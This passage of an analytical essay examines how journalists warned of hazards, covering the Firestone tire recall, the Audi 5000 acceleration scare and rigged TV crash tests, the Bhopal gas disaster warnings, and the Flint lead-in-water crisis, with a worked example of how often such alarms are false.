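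The recall came six months after KHOU's report and two years after State Farm's e-mail. Tauzin called the broadcast the catalyst, and the committee's chairman, Tom Bliley, said the recall might never have happened without it. Jacques Nasser, the chief executive of Ford, said the journalists deserved a medal, though by then he had an interest in directing attention to Firestone. The best support for crediting the broadcast comes from NHTSA, which had a strong incentive to claim that it would have found the problem itself, yet Tyson said that even with hindsight he did not see enough evidence to open an investigation before May.

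A frightening report about a sound tire would also make people call, so the increase in complaints alone would not have proved that the tires were defective. But Firestone had received 772 claims in 1999, before KHOU broadcast anything. NHTSA also collected tires at random, examined them by shearography, which detects separations inside a tire, and found far more severe cracks in Firestone's tires than in competitors' tires. In October 2001, the agency made an initial decision that similar tires outside the August 2000 recall were defective too. By then it had reports of 192 deaths and more than 500 injuries involving both groups of tires.

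### The TREAD Act

Congress responded in October 2000 with the Transportation Recall Enhancement, Accountability, and Documentation (TREAD) Act. It required manufacturers to send NHTSA regular data on property damage claims and communications with customers, and to report deaths or serious injuries that a defect might have caused, at home or abroad. Manufacturers could no longer keep this information to themselves until an investigation began. Congress also raised the budget of NHTSA's defects office from $8.9 million to $16.1 million in a year. NHTSA's *Reporting of Information and Documents About Potential Defects* set out the detailed rule in 2002. The rule also covered customer satisfaction campaigns, which is what Ford had called its tire replacements in Venezuela.

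The Act dealt with the two largest gaps in the Firestone case, the company's claims and Ford's actions abroad. It did not require insurers or plaintiffs' lawyers to report anything, so a warning like Boyden's would still have depended on someone choosing to send it. It also could not ensure that the agency would use the data well. The auditors found in 2002 that staff had about 12 minutes to assess each complaint and searched the database by keyword. For one minivan, a search for "brakes" returned 77 complaints, while "braking" returned 13. The title of the DOT Office of Inspector General's *NHTSA Has Not Fully Established and Applied Its Risk-Based Process* (2023) suggests that this weakness persisted through several rounds of reform.

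Reporters have gained less from the Act than NHTSA has. In a later case involving Chinese-made tires, consumer groups complained that the agency had failed to release its early-warning data, according to AftermarketNews. Critics blamed the tires for at least two deaths. Manufacturers and NHTSA argued that publishing some of the data could harm competition, so a reporter with a suspicion like Werner's may still have to collect cases from lawyers and owners.

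### The Audi that surged forward

The Audi 5000 was a German luxury car, and about a quarter of a million were on American roads in 1987. Multinational Monitor (1987), a magazine critical of large corporations, reported that 107 owners had complained of sudden acceleration by early 1982. Audi found nothing wrong with the cars but suggested that floor mats could trap the accelerator pedal, and it began a series of recalls. The complaints continued, and by 1987 the magazine reported a total of 1,500 accidents, more than 400 injuries and seven deaths.

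*60 Minutes* broadcast its 17-minute report on November 23, 1986. Drivers told the reporter, Ed Bradley, that they had been pressing the brake when the car shot forward. The most dramatic witness was a mother who had run over her six-year-old son. *The Audi 5000 Intended Unintended Acceleration Debacle* (The Truth About Cars, 2010) reports that, according to the police report, her foot had slipped off the brake and onto the accelerator. The article also points out that the drivers' account required two separate failures, because the brakes would have had to fail just as the engine raced. It says the broadcast nearly caused Audi to collapse in the American market.

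NHTSA commissioned a study from the Department of Transportation's research centre in Cambridge, Massachusetts. *An Examination of Sudden Acceleration* (Pollard and Sussman, 1989) covered incidents in which a car accelerated hard from a standstill or very low speed and the brakes seemed not to work. It attributed the problem mainly to drivers pressing the wrong pedal. These drivers could honestly report that the brakes had failed, because someone who believes their foot is on the brake will press harder when the car surges and remember that the brake did nothing.

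The study did not fully clear Audi's design. It identified poor pedal design and placement as one thing that could lead a driver to press the accelerator by mistake, according to the engineering magazine Machine Design. Before the study appeared, Audi had already begun to fit a shift lock, which prevents the driver from moving the lever out of park without pressing the brake. Reports of sudden acceleration fell once cars had it, according to *Manufacturing the Audi Scare* (1989), a Wall Street Journal opinion article hostile to Audi's critics. A shift lock would do little about a faulty engine or failed brakes, so the decline supports the pedal explanation, although fading public attention and lower sales could also have reduced reports. In an experiment described in *Pedal Errors in Late-Model Automobiles* (Tomerlin and Vernoy, 1990), drivers in stationary cars made 26 pedal errors, 14 of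 them typical of unintended acceleration.

*NHTSA's 1989 Pollard and Sussman Report Concluding Pedal Confusion is the Cause* (Belt, 2025) argues that the finding is wrong and disputes how NHTSA tested the brakes. The agency considered a petition against the study in April 2000 and found no reason to act on it. Claybrook's objection is different and probably more important. She told KPBS's *Runaway Cars* (2010) that NHTSA mostly dismissed later complaints of sudden acceleration because it assumed the driver had panicked. The National Academies confirm that the agency kept sorting complaints by criteria from the 1989 study. This saves investigators time if pedal errors explain most cases, but it could lead them to discard reports of a real fault in another car.

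The *60 Minutes* report was a false alarm about the hazard it described, an Audi that overpowered its own brakes. But the injuries were real, and a better pedal layout or an earlier shift lock might have prevented some of them. A report on why drivers confused the pedals so often in this car would have been more accurate and more useful to owners.

### Two staged demonstrations

*60 Minutes* also showed a driverless Audi lurching forward. Viewers did not learn that William Rosenbluth, a consultant for people suing Audi, had drilled a hole in the transmission and fed pressure into it from outside. Soltani's *Audi Investigated for Unintended Acceleration* reports Rosenbluth's statement that the programme had asked to film one of his tests and knew what he was doing. The demonstration was worthless as evidence because, although it showed that pressure in the wrong place could move the accelerator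 pedal, it did not show that such pressure had ever built up in an owner's car.

In a segment broadcast on November 17, 1992, *Dateline NBC* crashed a car into a General Motors pickup to show that the fuel tanks on its sides could explode. GM sued NBC the following February. The next day, the network admitted on air that it had used incendiary devices to make sure that leaking fuel would catch fire, according to the Los Angeles Times' *NBC Admits It Rigged Crash, Settles GM Suit*. NBC's consultants maintained that a broken headlamp had started the fire, but the network should still have told viewers about the devices. Unlike the Audi film, the test concerned a hazard supported by other evidence. GM had already lost several lawsuits over its fuel tanks, according to *Communications and Media Law*. Days before the admission, an Atlanta jury had awarded $105.2 million to the family of a teenager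 who died in one of the trucks, a verdict that GM appealed. The scandal turned attention from the trucks to NBC, whose president of news resigned in March 1993. It also made the charge against the trucks easier to dismiss, even though the rigged test had no bearing on the earlier crashes.

### How many alarms would be false

Honest reporters can raise many false alarms even if their checks reject most baseless suspicions. Suppose, for illustration, that they look into 1,000 suspicions about products, of which 20 are real hazards. Their checks confirm 80 percent of the real hazards and wrongly confirm 5 percent of the other 980. They will then report 16 real hazards and 49 false ones, so only about one report in four will be right.

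A second check changes the result greatly if it is just as accurate and independent of the first, meaning that it does not tend to make the same mistakes:

| | Real hazards confirmed | False alarms | Share of reports that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| One check | 16 | 49 | 25% |
| Two independent checks | 12.8 | 2.5 | 84% |
| Two checks, the second passing half of the first one's errors | 12.8 | 24.5 | 34% |

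The ratio improves from about one hit for every three false alarms to five hits for every false alarm, but the reporters now miss about seven of the 20 real hazards instead of four. The last row shows how much the result depends on the second expert being independent. A second expert who works for the same lawyers, or relies on the same owners' memories, may add very little.

Better leads also help. If 200 of the 1,000 suspicions were real, a single check would produce 160 hits and 40 false alarms. When a check supports their suspicion, reporters who started from insurance claims or a cluster of lawsuits are therefore more likely to be right than those who started from a frightening anecdote, even if they checked no more carefully.

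In the Audi case, the owners' accounts and Rosenbluth's demonstration came from people with a claim against the company. The police report gave *60 Minutes* a more independent check. KHOU's experts also tended to testify against tire makers, so its evidence was less independent than it might have seemed. NHTSA provided the strongest second check, since it could compare Firestone's claims and tires with those of a competitor. Within six months of KHOU's report, it had learned enough to suggest a recall. Pollard and Sussman published their study more than two years after the Audi broadcast, too late to protect Audi's American business.

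## The warnings before the Bhopal gas disaster, 1982 to 1984

On the night of December 2, 1984, a toxic gas escaped from a pesticide factory in Bhopal, the capital of the Indian state of Madhya Pradesh, and killed thousands of people. Rajkumar Keswani, a local journalist, had been warning of such a disaster for more than two years. His articles did not lead even to an official inquiry, whereas the reports on the Pinto and the Firestone tires each led to a recall within a year. The plant became more dangerous after he began to write about it.

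### A pesticide made from a dangerous liquid

Union Carbide India Limited ran the factory, and its American parent, Union Carbide Corporation, held 50.9 percent of the shares. The plant made a pesticide called Sevin from methyl isocyanate (MIC), which it had produced on site since 1980. The Court of Chief Judicial Magistrate, Bhopal, explained in *State of Madhya Pradesh vs. Warren Anderson and Others* (2010) why MIC is so hard to store. It boils at 39°C, and its vapour is highly toxic and heavier than air, so a cloud stays near the ground. It gives off heat when it reacts with water, and traces of iron or other metals can make it react with itself. The heat speeds up the reaction until the liquid boils violently. Union Carbide's manual therefore instructed users to keep large tanks below 15°C, and preferably at about 0°C.

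Workers made MIC from phosgene, a gas used as a weapon in the First World War. In December 1981, a phosgene leak killed Mohammed Ashraf, a maintenance fitter working on one of the pipes. *The Crime of Union Carbide 05*, an article by N. D. Jayaprakash for the Bhopal Medical Appeal, a charity that treats survivors, reports that managers accused Ashraf of ignoring safety precautions, while his colleagues blamed the head of production. In February 1982, another phosgene leak left 16 workers critically ill during a visit by senior executives from the United States. A union leader counted at least ten accidents during the plant's Safety Week in April.

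### What Keswani published

Keswani edited and published *Rapat*, a small Hindi weekly in Bhopal. According to the Bhopal Medical Appeal's *Rajkumar Keswani, Journalist Who Predicted Bhopal, Dies of Covid*, he spent almost nine months on his first article, with help from two former employees whom the factory had fired. He must have started at about the time of Ashraf's death. The accidents the two workers had lived through were real, and the state government confirmed Ashraf's death that same year, though the company could have called the workers unreliable because they might hold a grudge over being fired.

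The first article was headlined "Save, please, save this city". The charity's obituary dates it to September 26, 1982, but Jayaprakash gives September 17. Sinha, in *The Bhopal Marathon*, quotes its central prediction, that everyone in Bhopal would be dead within an hour, or an hour and a half at most. On October 1, Keswani told his readers they were sitting on the mouth of a volcano. A third article followed on October 8.

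By then Keswani had some confirmation. On October 5, MIC escaped from a broken valve and seriously injured four workers. It also drifted into nearby homes, for the first time according to Jayaprakash, and people with burning eyes and trouble breathing fled for several hours. The leak was small, but it showed that gas from the plant could reach the neighbours, so officials who doubted Keswani already had reason to think he might be right.

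He published further warnings in 1983, and on June 16, 1984, he wrote a long article for *Jansatta*, a leading national Hindi daily. He recalled in Outlook's *Every Breath A Stranglehold* that it ran under the headline "Bhopal on the edge of a volcano" and that nobody listened.

According to the Deccan Herald, between 1980 and 1984 the company halved the workforce, cut the MIC unit's crew from 12 to six and its maintenance staff from six to two, and reduced safety training from six months to two weeks. The Bhopal Medical Appeal's *The Crime of Union Carbide 06* reports that management switched off the refrigeration in June 1984, the month of the *Jansatta* article. Keswani (2010) put the saving on refrigerant at $37.68 a day. The Bhopal Medical Appeal also reports that in October management shut down the scrubber, a tower of alkaline solution meant to neutralise escaping gas, and then dismantled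 the flare tower, which burned off gas, for repairs.

Keswani also printed company documents in that later article, including a confidential note from February 1984 recording that cutting 335 jobs had saved $1.25 million a year. He cannot have used all of these documents in his warnings, because some are telexes from August and September 1984. His early reporting seems to have relied mainly on what workers told him.

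### What the company's engineers and the minister found

In May 1982, four months before Keswani's first article, a team from Union Carbide's American headquarters inspected the plant and found 61 safety and maintenance problems, 30 of them major, according to *Bhopal Lives*. In their confidential report, the inspectors warned that equipment failure, operating problems or poor maintenance could cause a leak. Jayaprakash objects that the inspectors did not mention the basic design faults or that operators kept the refrigeration off most of the time.

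The audit was the best available check on Keswani's claims. The inspectors were engineers with full access to the plant, and although they worked for the company he was criticising, they also concluded that the plant could leak. But almost nobody outside the company could compare their findings with his while the report remained confidential. A regulator with the power to demand the report would have quickly learned more from it than Keswani could in nine months.

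After the disaster, Union Carbide's chairman, Warren Anderson, said that the parent company left most safety matters to its subsidiaries and had not known of problems at Bhopal, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Firm Calls ‘Deliberate’ Act Possible in Bhopal Disaster*. This is hard to reconcile with the 1982 audit, though he may have meant the plant's condition in late 1984, which the audit could not have shown. But the Los Angeles Times' *Carbide Warned Gas Could Leak in W. Virginia* (1985) reported that, three months before the disaster, the parent company's own safety experts had warned of a "real potential" for a catastrophic MIC leak at a nearly identical American plant, so the company knew that this kind of accident was possible.

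The state's legislators heard a more reassuring account. In 1982, two opposition members asked in the state assembly about the deaths of Ashraf and another fitter. The labour minister, Tara Singh Viyogi, confirmed that gas leaks had killed both men, one in 1975 and the other in 1981. He said he had inspected the factory himself and found adequate arrangements for any emergency, according to assembly records cited by the Indian newspaper DNA. The broadcaster NDTV attributes a similar assurance to the chief minister, Arjun Singh. Also in 1982, the company's own engineers listed 30 major problems at the plant. A politician touring the plant could see its scrubber and flare tower but could not tell whether they could handle a large leak.

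Like Keswani, the Bhopal lawyer Shahnawaz Khan raised the alarm from outside the company. The Deccan Herald's *Bhopal lawyer foresaw 1984 gas tragedy, sent notice to Union Carbide* (2024) reports that he sent the company a legal notice after Ashraf's death, and that the company rejected his charges as baseless. Khan then began collecting documents for a lawsuit, but the disaster came before he could file it.

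| Date | Warning | Time before the disaster | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 1982 | Audit by Union Carbide's American engineers | 2½ years | Company kept it confidential |
| September and October 1982 | Keswani's three articles in *Rapat* | 26 months | No inquiry |
| March 1983 | Khan's legal notice | 21 months | Company called it baseless |
| June 1984 | Keswani's article in *Jansatta* | 5½ months | No inquiry |

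### The leak and the number of deaths

Scientists who investigated for the Indian government estimated that about 500 litres of water entered tank 610 on the night of the disaster. At 11 p.m. an operator noticed that the pressure was higher than normal, according to *Union Carbide India Ltd, Bhopal, India. 3rd December 1984*, an account by HSE, the British safety regulator. Just over an hour later the pressure was rising fast, and the operator heard rumbling from the tank. The relief valve opened and gas drifted over the neighbouring houses. More than 40 tons of methyl isocyanate escaped, according to Broughton's *The Bhopal disaster and its aftermath*.

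Estimates of the death toll vary widely:

- Ayres and Rohatgi (1987), in *Bhopal*, gave at least 1,750 and probably as many as 2,500, and CounterPunch's *The Crime of Union Carbide* (2010) puts the first official figure at about 2,500.
- Broughton counts at least 3,800 immediate deaths and many thousands of premature ones later. Prosecutors charged the defendants with causing 3,828 or more.
- The Centre for Science and Environment, an Indian research and campaign group, gives more than 5,000.
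- Activists have suggested a total close to 20,000.

Much of the gap probably comes from people who died of their injuries months or years later, because these deaths are harder to attribute to the gas. About 3,800 is a reasonable figure for the immediate deaths, but too low for the total.

Keswani correctly predicted a sudden release that would kill people across the city, and roughly how fast it would happen, but he was wrong that everyone would die. By CounterPunch's figure, about 600,000 people lived in the affected wards, so even the activists' estimate of the death toll is little more than 3 percent of them. Like Dowie's estimate for the Pinto, Keswani's prediction was far too high, although the hazard was real. His first articles could not have reported that the scrubber and flare tower were out of use, because both were shut down two years later.

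### Why nothing followed

Keswani wrote directly to the chief minister, according to NDTV, so the state government had the warning however few people read *Rapat*. Even so, the most common explanation for why the warnings failed is that *Rapat* was too small to matter. *Twenty Years On* (2010), a study of how the Indian media covered Bhopal, argues that the English-language press then had all the influence and that policymakers ignored what appeared in regional languages. This convincingly explains why the articles of 1982 did not become a national story, but *Jansatta* was a national paper and its article changed nothing either.

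It is less clear whether other newsrooms ignored him. The charity's obituary says that the *Indian Express*, a national English-language paper, picked up his report, but *Twenty Years On* credits the Hindi press with the only explicit warning before the disaster. Even if the *Express* repeated the story, there is no sign that another newsroom did its own investigation of the plant. Television and radio could hardly have done so, because the state broadcasters had a rule against naming private companies. For several hours after the leak, state television identified Union Carbide only as a "multinational company". An Indian station therefore could not have done what KHOU did in Houston, where viewers recognised their own tires and called in. After thousands of people had died, the *New York Times* published a detailed investigation that, according to IRE, blamed the company's management, training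 and equipment and found similar weaknesses at several American plants. A second paper might have made the difference in 1982, but that is conjecture, and *Twenty Years On* leaves the question open.

Critics also blame the company's standing with the state government. Jayaprakash writes that its influence in Bhopal was so pervasive that few people were willing to listen to Keswani. Keswani pointed to the company's links with relatives of politicians and officials. These accounts come from critics looking back after the disaster, and none shows that anyone called off an inspection as a favour. The state assembly's proceedings offer somewhat better evidence. Mainstream's *Grim Warning from Bhopal* (2016) recalls a 1975 notice to move the plant, and a minister's reply to the assembly that the factory was "not a small stone". The government evidently did not want to move it, perhaps because of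 the company's connections, but any state government would have been reluctant to lose a large investment and the jobs it brought.

The factory inspectors may well have been weak, but this is poorly documented. *Twenty Years On* remarks in passing that they were conspicuously incapable of monitoring the plant, without giving their numbers or training. The confusion after the leak suggests how little people outside the company knew about MIC. On December 6, the *Indian Express* quoted experts who were convinced the gas was phosgene. If specialists could not identify the chemical after it had killed thousands, an ordinary inspector would have struggled to judge whether the tanks were safe. The authorities opened a criminal case over Ashraf's death, which the High Court quashed in 1989, but they seem to have treated the death as an accident to one worker rather than a sign of danger to the city.

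There was plenty of time to act, so all these explanations concern whether anyone would (see "When reporting gives early warning"). The government's scientists mainly blamed the needless storage of so much MIC in large tanks. The plant made only three or four tons of Sevin a day but stored about 90 tons of MIC, while factories in Belgium and West Germany used the chemical almost as soon as they made it. Union Carbide could have reduced the danger by producing less MIC until it had used up its stock. Lawyers for the company's Indian subsidiary disputed the value of other precautions, arguing that working refrigeration could not have prevented the escape and that nobody had foreseen the release of 28 tons of vapour in two hours. Keswani had not calculated the tonnage, but he had foreseen mass death in about that time. The magistrate's court concluded that his report could count as an alarm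 to both the government and the company.

The warning was correct and came more than two years before the leak, but it did not prevent the disaster. Even without changing the plant, officials could have saved lives by telling residents what the gas was and how to escape it. The court found that there were no plans for a catastrophe, and that people who ran inhaled more gas than those who had a vehicle. Keswani lived about two kilometres from the factory. On the night of the leak, he told his family to cover their noses with wet handkerchiefs and sent his parents away from the plant. He then rode his scooter towards it until the crowd coming the other way warned him to turn back.

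## Lead in the water of Flint, Michigan, 2014 to 2016

In April 2014, the city of Flint stopped buying treated Lake Huron water from Detroit and began drawing its tap water from the Flint River, without adding the chemical that had kept lead from leaching out of its old pipes. Flint has about 100,000 residents, more than half of them Black. For over a year, officials told them that the water was safe. In July 2015 Curt Guyette, an investigative reporter at the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) of Michigan, published a memo in which a federal water expert explained why the water was probably unsafe. Flint went back to Detroit's water three months later, a much quicker response than the Pinto or Firestone recalls, but by then people had been using river water for almost 18 months.

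### River water in lead pipes

Flint's voters had little say in the change. In 2011 Governor Rick Snyder declared a financial emergency in the city and put it under an emergency manager, who answered to the governor and could overrule the mayor and council. Flint planned to join a new regional pipeline from Lake Huron, but its water contract with Detroit ended at least 18 months before anyone expected the pipeline to be ready. According to the residents' lawyers in *Concerned Pastors for Social Action v. Khouri*, a later lawsuit, the manager turned down Detroit's offer to negotiate a short-term contract. The water plant switched to the river on April 25, 2014.

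About 15,000 of Flint's service lines, the pipes that connect buildings to the water main, contained lead, according to Michigan Public's *How dropping two of Flint's lead test numbers changed things* (2015). Detroit had made such pipes safer by adding orthophosphate to the water, which reacts with lead to form a coating that dissolves poorly. Over decades, scale containing lead also built up in the pipes. Miguel Del Toral, a drinking water specialist at the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), told the ACLU of Michigan that when Flint stopped adding corrosion-control chemicals, this toxic scale could come loose and flow into people's homes.

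A second treatment probably made the corrosion worse. The plant needed a lot of chlorine to disinfect the dirty river water, and the chlorine produced trihalomethanes, which can cause cancer. To reduce them, the plant added ferric chloride, which raised the level of chloride relative to sulfate. This can speed up galvanic corrosion, the electrical reaction that eats away lead where it touches another metal.

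Federal rules require corrosion control in any water system that serves more than 50,000 people. The state attorney general later estimated that corrosion control would have cost Flint no more than $200 a day.

### Brown water and rusting engine parts

*Environmental Justice?* (Jackson, 2017), a study for the Shorenstein Center on media and politics, traces the complaints month by month. Within four weeks of the switch, resident Bethany Hazard told Ron Fonger of the *Flint Journal* that her water was murky and foamy. Others described brown or yellow water, rashes and hair loss. The city told some neighbourhoods to boil their water that summer because of bacteria, and in January 2015 it told residents that trihalomethanes had exceeded the legal limit. Each time, officials said the water was safe. In March the council voted 7 to 1 to return to Detroit's water, but the emergency manager refused.

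Lead has no colour, taste or smell, so none of these complaints was direct evidence of it. The best early clue came from General Motors, which stopped using the city's water in October 2014 because it was corroding engine parts. Gayle Fish, who lived in a nearby town, wrote to the *Flint Journal* to ask what the water was doing to people's bodies, food, clothes and pipes. She asked the right question nine months before Guyette published the memo, but Jackson doesn't describe any reporter putting it to a corrosion engineer.

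### Del Toral's memo

LeeAnne Walters, a mother of four, used to replace the iron filter on her water supply every six months. According to the EPA's *Timeline of Events* (2015), after the switch she had to replace it every few weeks, and eventually every 6 to 14 days. Early in 2015 the city tested her tap water twice and found 104 and then 397 parts per billion (ppb) of lead. The federal action level, above which a water system may have to take further steps, is 15 ppb. State officials blamed the plumbing in her house.

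Walters found Del Toral, who visited the house and saw that almost all the plumbing was plastic, so the lead was coming from the service line outside. He put her in touch with Marc Edwards, a Virginia Tech professor who had helped expose lead in Washington, D.C.'s water a decade earlier. Edwards's laboratory tested samples from her tap and found between 200 and 13,200 ppb of lead. The highest reading was more than twice the level at which the EPA classifies water as hazardous waste. After the switch, the blood lead level of one of her children had risen from 2 to 6.5 micrograms per decilitre.

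In *High Lead Levels in Flint, Michigan*, a memo to his superior dated June 24, Del Toral (2015) argued that the danger extended well beyond one house. He expected lead levels to rise without corrosion control, and lead service lines were common throughout Flint. He also expected the city's tests to miss the problem, because the city told residents to "pre-flush" their taps before collecting a sample. He recommended that the EPA examine whether Flint was breaking the corrosion rule and whether it was leaving out relevant samples that residents had requested. In an email quoted in E&E News' *EPA official warned of ‘public health disaster’*, he wrote that failing to warn residents "borders on criminal neglect".

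According to Jackson, Del Toral gave Walters a copy of the memo and she passed it to Guyette. Del Toral then spoke to Guyette on the record, as a private citizen, because EPA rules required staff to send interview requests through the agency's press office. Guyette also asked the city and state for comment. A city spokesman replied that Flint followed all required testing procedures and that the state had not required corrosion-control chemicals. The state's Department of Environmental Quality did not reply to Guyette. In an email to the EPA, however, the state had claimed that Flint was using "optimized" corrosion control.

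Guyette published on July 9. Steve Carmody of Michigan Radio, now Michigan Public, also had the memo that month. He recalled in Michigan Public's *After blowing the whistle on Flint's water* (2016) that the EPA would not discuss it because it was not final. On July 13, the station's *Leaked internal memo shows federal regulators' concerns about lead in Flint's water* (2015) quoted Brad Wurfel, the state environmental department's spokesman, as saying that anyone worried about lead "can relax" because tests of at least 170 homes showed that Walters's house was an outlier.

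Her house was indeed an extreme case. Edwards said he had never seen such high lead levels in an American home in his 25-year career. Del Toral had explained why other homes were at risk but had not measured how many were affected. Wurfel's reassurance therefore depended on whether the official tests were reliable.

### How Flint passed its lead test

According to the City of Flint's *Frequently Asked Questions*, a water system exceeds the action level for lead only if more than 10 percent of its samples contain over 15 ppb, which puts the 90th percentile above 15 ppb. The action level does not limit the lead in any single tap, so a city could pass with 1,000 ppb in nine samples out of a hundred if the other 91 were low.

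Flint collected 71 water samples in the first half of 2015, and the state told the city to drop two, which contained 104 and 20 ppb of lead. A city is over the limit if more than 10 percent of its samples contain more than 15 ppb. Michigan Public calculated that Flint was over the limit with all 71 samples and under it with the remaining 69. This implies that exactly eight of the original samples were above 15 ppb. Seven would have been less than 10 percent of 71, and nine would have left seven after the state's decision, which is still more than 10 percent of 69.

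| Samples counted | Above 15 ppb | Share | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 71 | 8 | 11.3% | Over the limit |
| 70, with one high sample dropped | 7 | 10.0% | 15.5 ppb, just over |
| 69, with both dropped | 6 | 8.7% | Under the limit |

In the middle row, the 90th percentile falls between a sample above 15 ppb and one that is not, so its value depends on the method of calculation. The station calculated 15.5 ppb after asking the head of a university mathematics department for help. By that calculation, Flint could pass only if the state excluded both samples. Otherwise the city would have had to warn residents, start treating the water, and perhaps replace pipes.

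According to Michigan Public's *Expert says Michigan officials changed a Flint lead report* (2015), the state said it excluded the 104 ppb sample because Walters's home had a filter, and the other sample because it came from a business. The rules exclude homes with filters because a filter can make the result too low, which was a poor reason to discard the highest result of the year. Dan Wyant, the head of the state department, denied that his staff had dropped the samples on purpose. Elin Betanzo, who had worked in the EPA's drinking water office for eight years, argued that a high result should count even if the site did not belong in the sample.

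The state was also strict about these two samples but tolerated larger faults in the rest. The city should have tested the homes most likely to have lead in their pipes, but it did not know which homes those were. ACLU of Michigan's *Lead Astray* reports that only 13 of the 71 homes were among the 100 the city had tested the year before, although Edwards said the law required the city to use many of the same sites. Late in the sampling period, the state warned the city that its samples so far were over the limit. According to WFNT's *Did the Flint Water Department Try to Hide Elevated Lead Levels?*, Guyette found that 7 of the 30 samples collected after this warning came from a single street.

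Pre-flushing also lowered the results. The city told residents to run their taps for five minutes the night before they took a sample, which washed out water that had been standing in the pipes and collecting lead. None of this proves that anyone intended to hide the lead, but *Final Report* (Davis, Kolb and colleagues, 2016), by a task force that Snyder appointed, concluded that the state department had misapplied the rule and so underreported the lead.

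### Testing the taps and the children

That summer, Edwards and Flint residents organised their own survey. Guyette helped plan it and went door to door with activists. According to CJR's *How an investigative journalist helped prove a city was being poisoned* (2015), they handed out 300 test kits in a little over two weeks and got 277 back.

More than 10 percent of the survey's samples contained over 25 ppb of lead, so the 90th percentile was above 25 ppb. The state had reported a figure below 15. People worried about their water may have been more willing to take part, which could have raised the result. But the organisers tried to cover as many postal districts as possible, and the official test was itself supposed to sample the homes at highest risk. The survey was therefore better evidence about the risk than the official test. A state spokesman said the survey's organisers were "fanning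 political flames irresponsibly".

Mona Hanna-Attisha, a paediatrician at Flint's Hurley Medical Center, had compared blood tests from before and after the switch, using data on more than 1,700 children. On September 24 she announced that the share of children with elevated blood lead had risen from 2.1 to 4 percent, and to more than 6 percent in some of the poorest neighbourhoods. A state health official said the water could not be the cause. The *Detroit Free Press* then analysed the state's data and found that it matched hers. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the federal public health agency, later found a similar rise, from 3.1 to 5 percent, in a study of 7,300 young children.

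The city issued its first lead advisory on September 25. Within days the county told residents not to drink unfiltered tap water unless a test had shown it was safe. Snyder announced the return to Detroit's water on October 8, and the plant switched on October 16.

### A reporter paid by an advocacy group

Guyette had spent 18 years at the *Metro Times*, a Detroit weekly, before the ACLU of Michigan hired him in 2013 to investigate the emergency manager law. The Ford Foundation paid for his post. The assignment brought him to Flint before most reporters from outside the city. He told On the Media, a public radio programme, that the *Metro Times* had no budget for records requests by the time he left. He thought neither a paper like that nor a small or mid-sized daily could have supported the work.

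Guyette's employer, the ACLU of Michigan, also joined the residents' lawsuit over the water, which ended in an $87 million settlement to replace lead pipes. Officials used his position there to discredit him. One state employee put "reporter" in quotation marks in an email about him, and a city email described his short film about the water as a reason to doubt his objectivity. Guyette told CJR that he was "walking a line" between journalism and activism, and that he would also have published a result showing that the water was safe. Because the tests found lead, nobody can know how he or the ACLU would have handled such a result.

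Readers did not have to trust Guyette to accept his main findings, however. The memo came from the EPA, and the dropped samples appeared in government records. Edwards's laboratory analysed the water, and Hanna-Attisha used separate hospital data. The *Free Press* provided the most independent check, because it had no part in the survey and worked from the state's figures. The Audi report had lacked such independent support.

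Guyette published the first strong evidence that lead was a citywide danger, and he helped organise the tests that measured it. The Hillman Foundation's prize citation, *The Flint Water Crisis* (2016), gives him too much credit by saying he first brought the crisis to the public's attention, because the *Flint Journal* had been covering the water since spring 2014.

### What the rest of the press did

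Jackson argues that national news organisations failed Flint. The *New York Times* published its first story in March 2015, nearly a year after the switch. The story gave six paragraphs to assurances from the mayor and emergency manager but only one sentence to the council members who wanted to stop using river water, and it did not mention that General Motors had stopped using it. With a few exceptions, such as *The Atlantic* and Al Jazeera America, national outlets did not return to the story until late September. The most sustained attention came after officials declared emergencies at the turn of the year.

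Jackson argues that editors did not treat poor, mostly Black residents as credible until doctors and scientists confirmed their accounts. Some editors partly agreed, including Marty Baron of the *Washington Post*, who said his paper could have done more sooner. The *Times* blamed a shortage of staff in the Midwest. Jackson gives a detailed history of the coverage but does not compare it with coverage of a similar failure in a richer or whiter city, so he cannot separate the effect of race from the effects of distance, staffing and technical difficulty.

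A national reporter could have found more in March 2015. The city had just measured dangerous levels of lead in Walters's water, and the *Flint Journal* had already quoted her in January. An investigation that spring might have led to the warning a few months earlier, though Edwards did not test her water until the end of April.

Local journalists have a much better record. Joseph Davis of the Society of Environmental Journalists points out that Fonger questioned the switch within days and wrote more than 250 stories about the water. He also praises Michigan Radio, the *Detroit News* and the *Free Press*. Hanna-Attisha told Jackson that "we would be nowhere without" Guyette and the *Flint Journal*'s coverage. Jack Lessenberry claimed in a commentary for Michigan Public that none of the reporters doing the best work came from a newspaper or commercial broadcaster. He was right that non-profit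 reporting was important, and he connected this with the decline of newspapers (see "When reporting gives early warning"), but he overlooked Fonger's stories and the *Free Press*'s analysis of the blood data.

Even good local coverage had limits. For more than a year, reporters printed residents' complaints alongside official assurances, but readers had no measurements to help them judge which were right. More stories of this kind would probably have changed little. Kaffer, a *Free Press* columnist, told CJR that experts were reluctant to speak to her about Flint even off the record, and that the memo and lead tests finally gave reporters and residents a way to question the state.

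### How much exposure came first

| Date | Event | Time on river water |
|---|---|---|
| October 13, 2014 | *Flint Journal* reports General Motors' decision | 5½ months |
| July 9, 2015 | Guyette publishes the memo | 14½ months |
| September 24, 2015 | Hanna-Attisha announces her findings | 17 months |
| September 25, 2015 | City issues its first lead advisory | 17 months |
| October 16, 2015 | Flint returns to Detroit's water | Almost 18 months |

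When Guyette published the memo, about four-fifths of Flint's time on river water had already passed. Residents noticed almost immediately that something was wrong, but the first alarming lead results came only because Walters persisted. Del Toral then worked out the cause. Guyette made Del Toral's explanation public and helped Edwards and the residents measure the extent of the problem, and Hanna-Attisha showed that children were absorbing more lead. The press thus contributed little to finding the lead and a great deal to verifying and publicizing the danger.

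Regulators could have acted earlier. The EPA's inspector general concluded in 2016 that the agency had enough information in June 2015 to issue an emergency order. Gina McCarthy, who then ran the agency, said her officials "couldn't get a straight answer" from the state, according to PBS's *Watchdog says EPA delayed Flint emergency order*. The city took 11 weeks after the memo became public to issue an advisory, which needed no new pipes or equipment.

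Fewer children had elevated blood lead than some accounts suggest. Jackson writes at one point that thousands of children had high levels, but he also reports a federal estimate of about 200. The CDC found that the share of children above the threshold rose by 1.9 percentage points, which would mean about 180 more children among the roughly 9,600 under six who lived in homes on the Flint system. But thousands of children may have drunk contaminated water, and there is no known safe level of lead. Blood tests can also miss earlier exposure, because blood lead falls after a child stops drinking the water.

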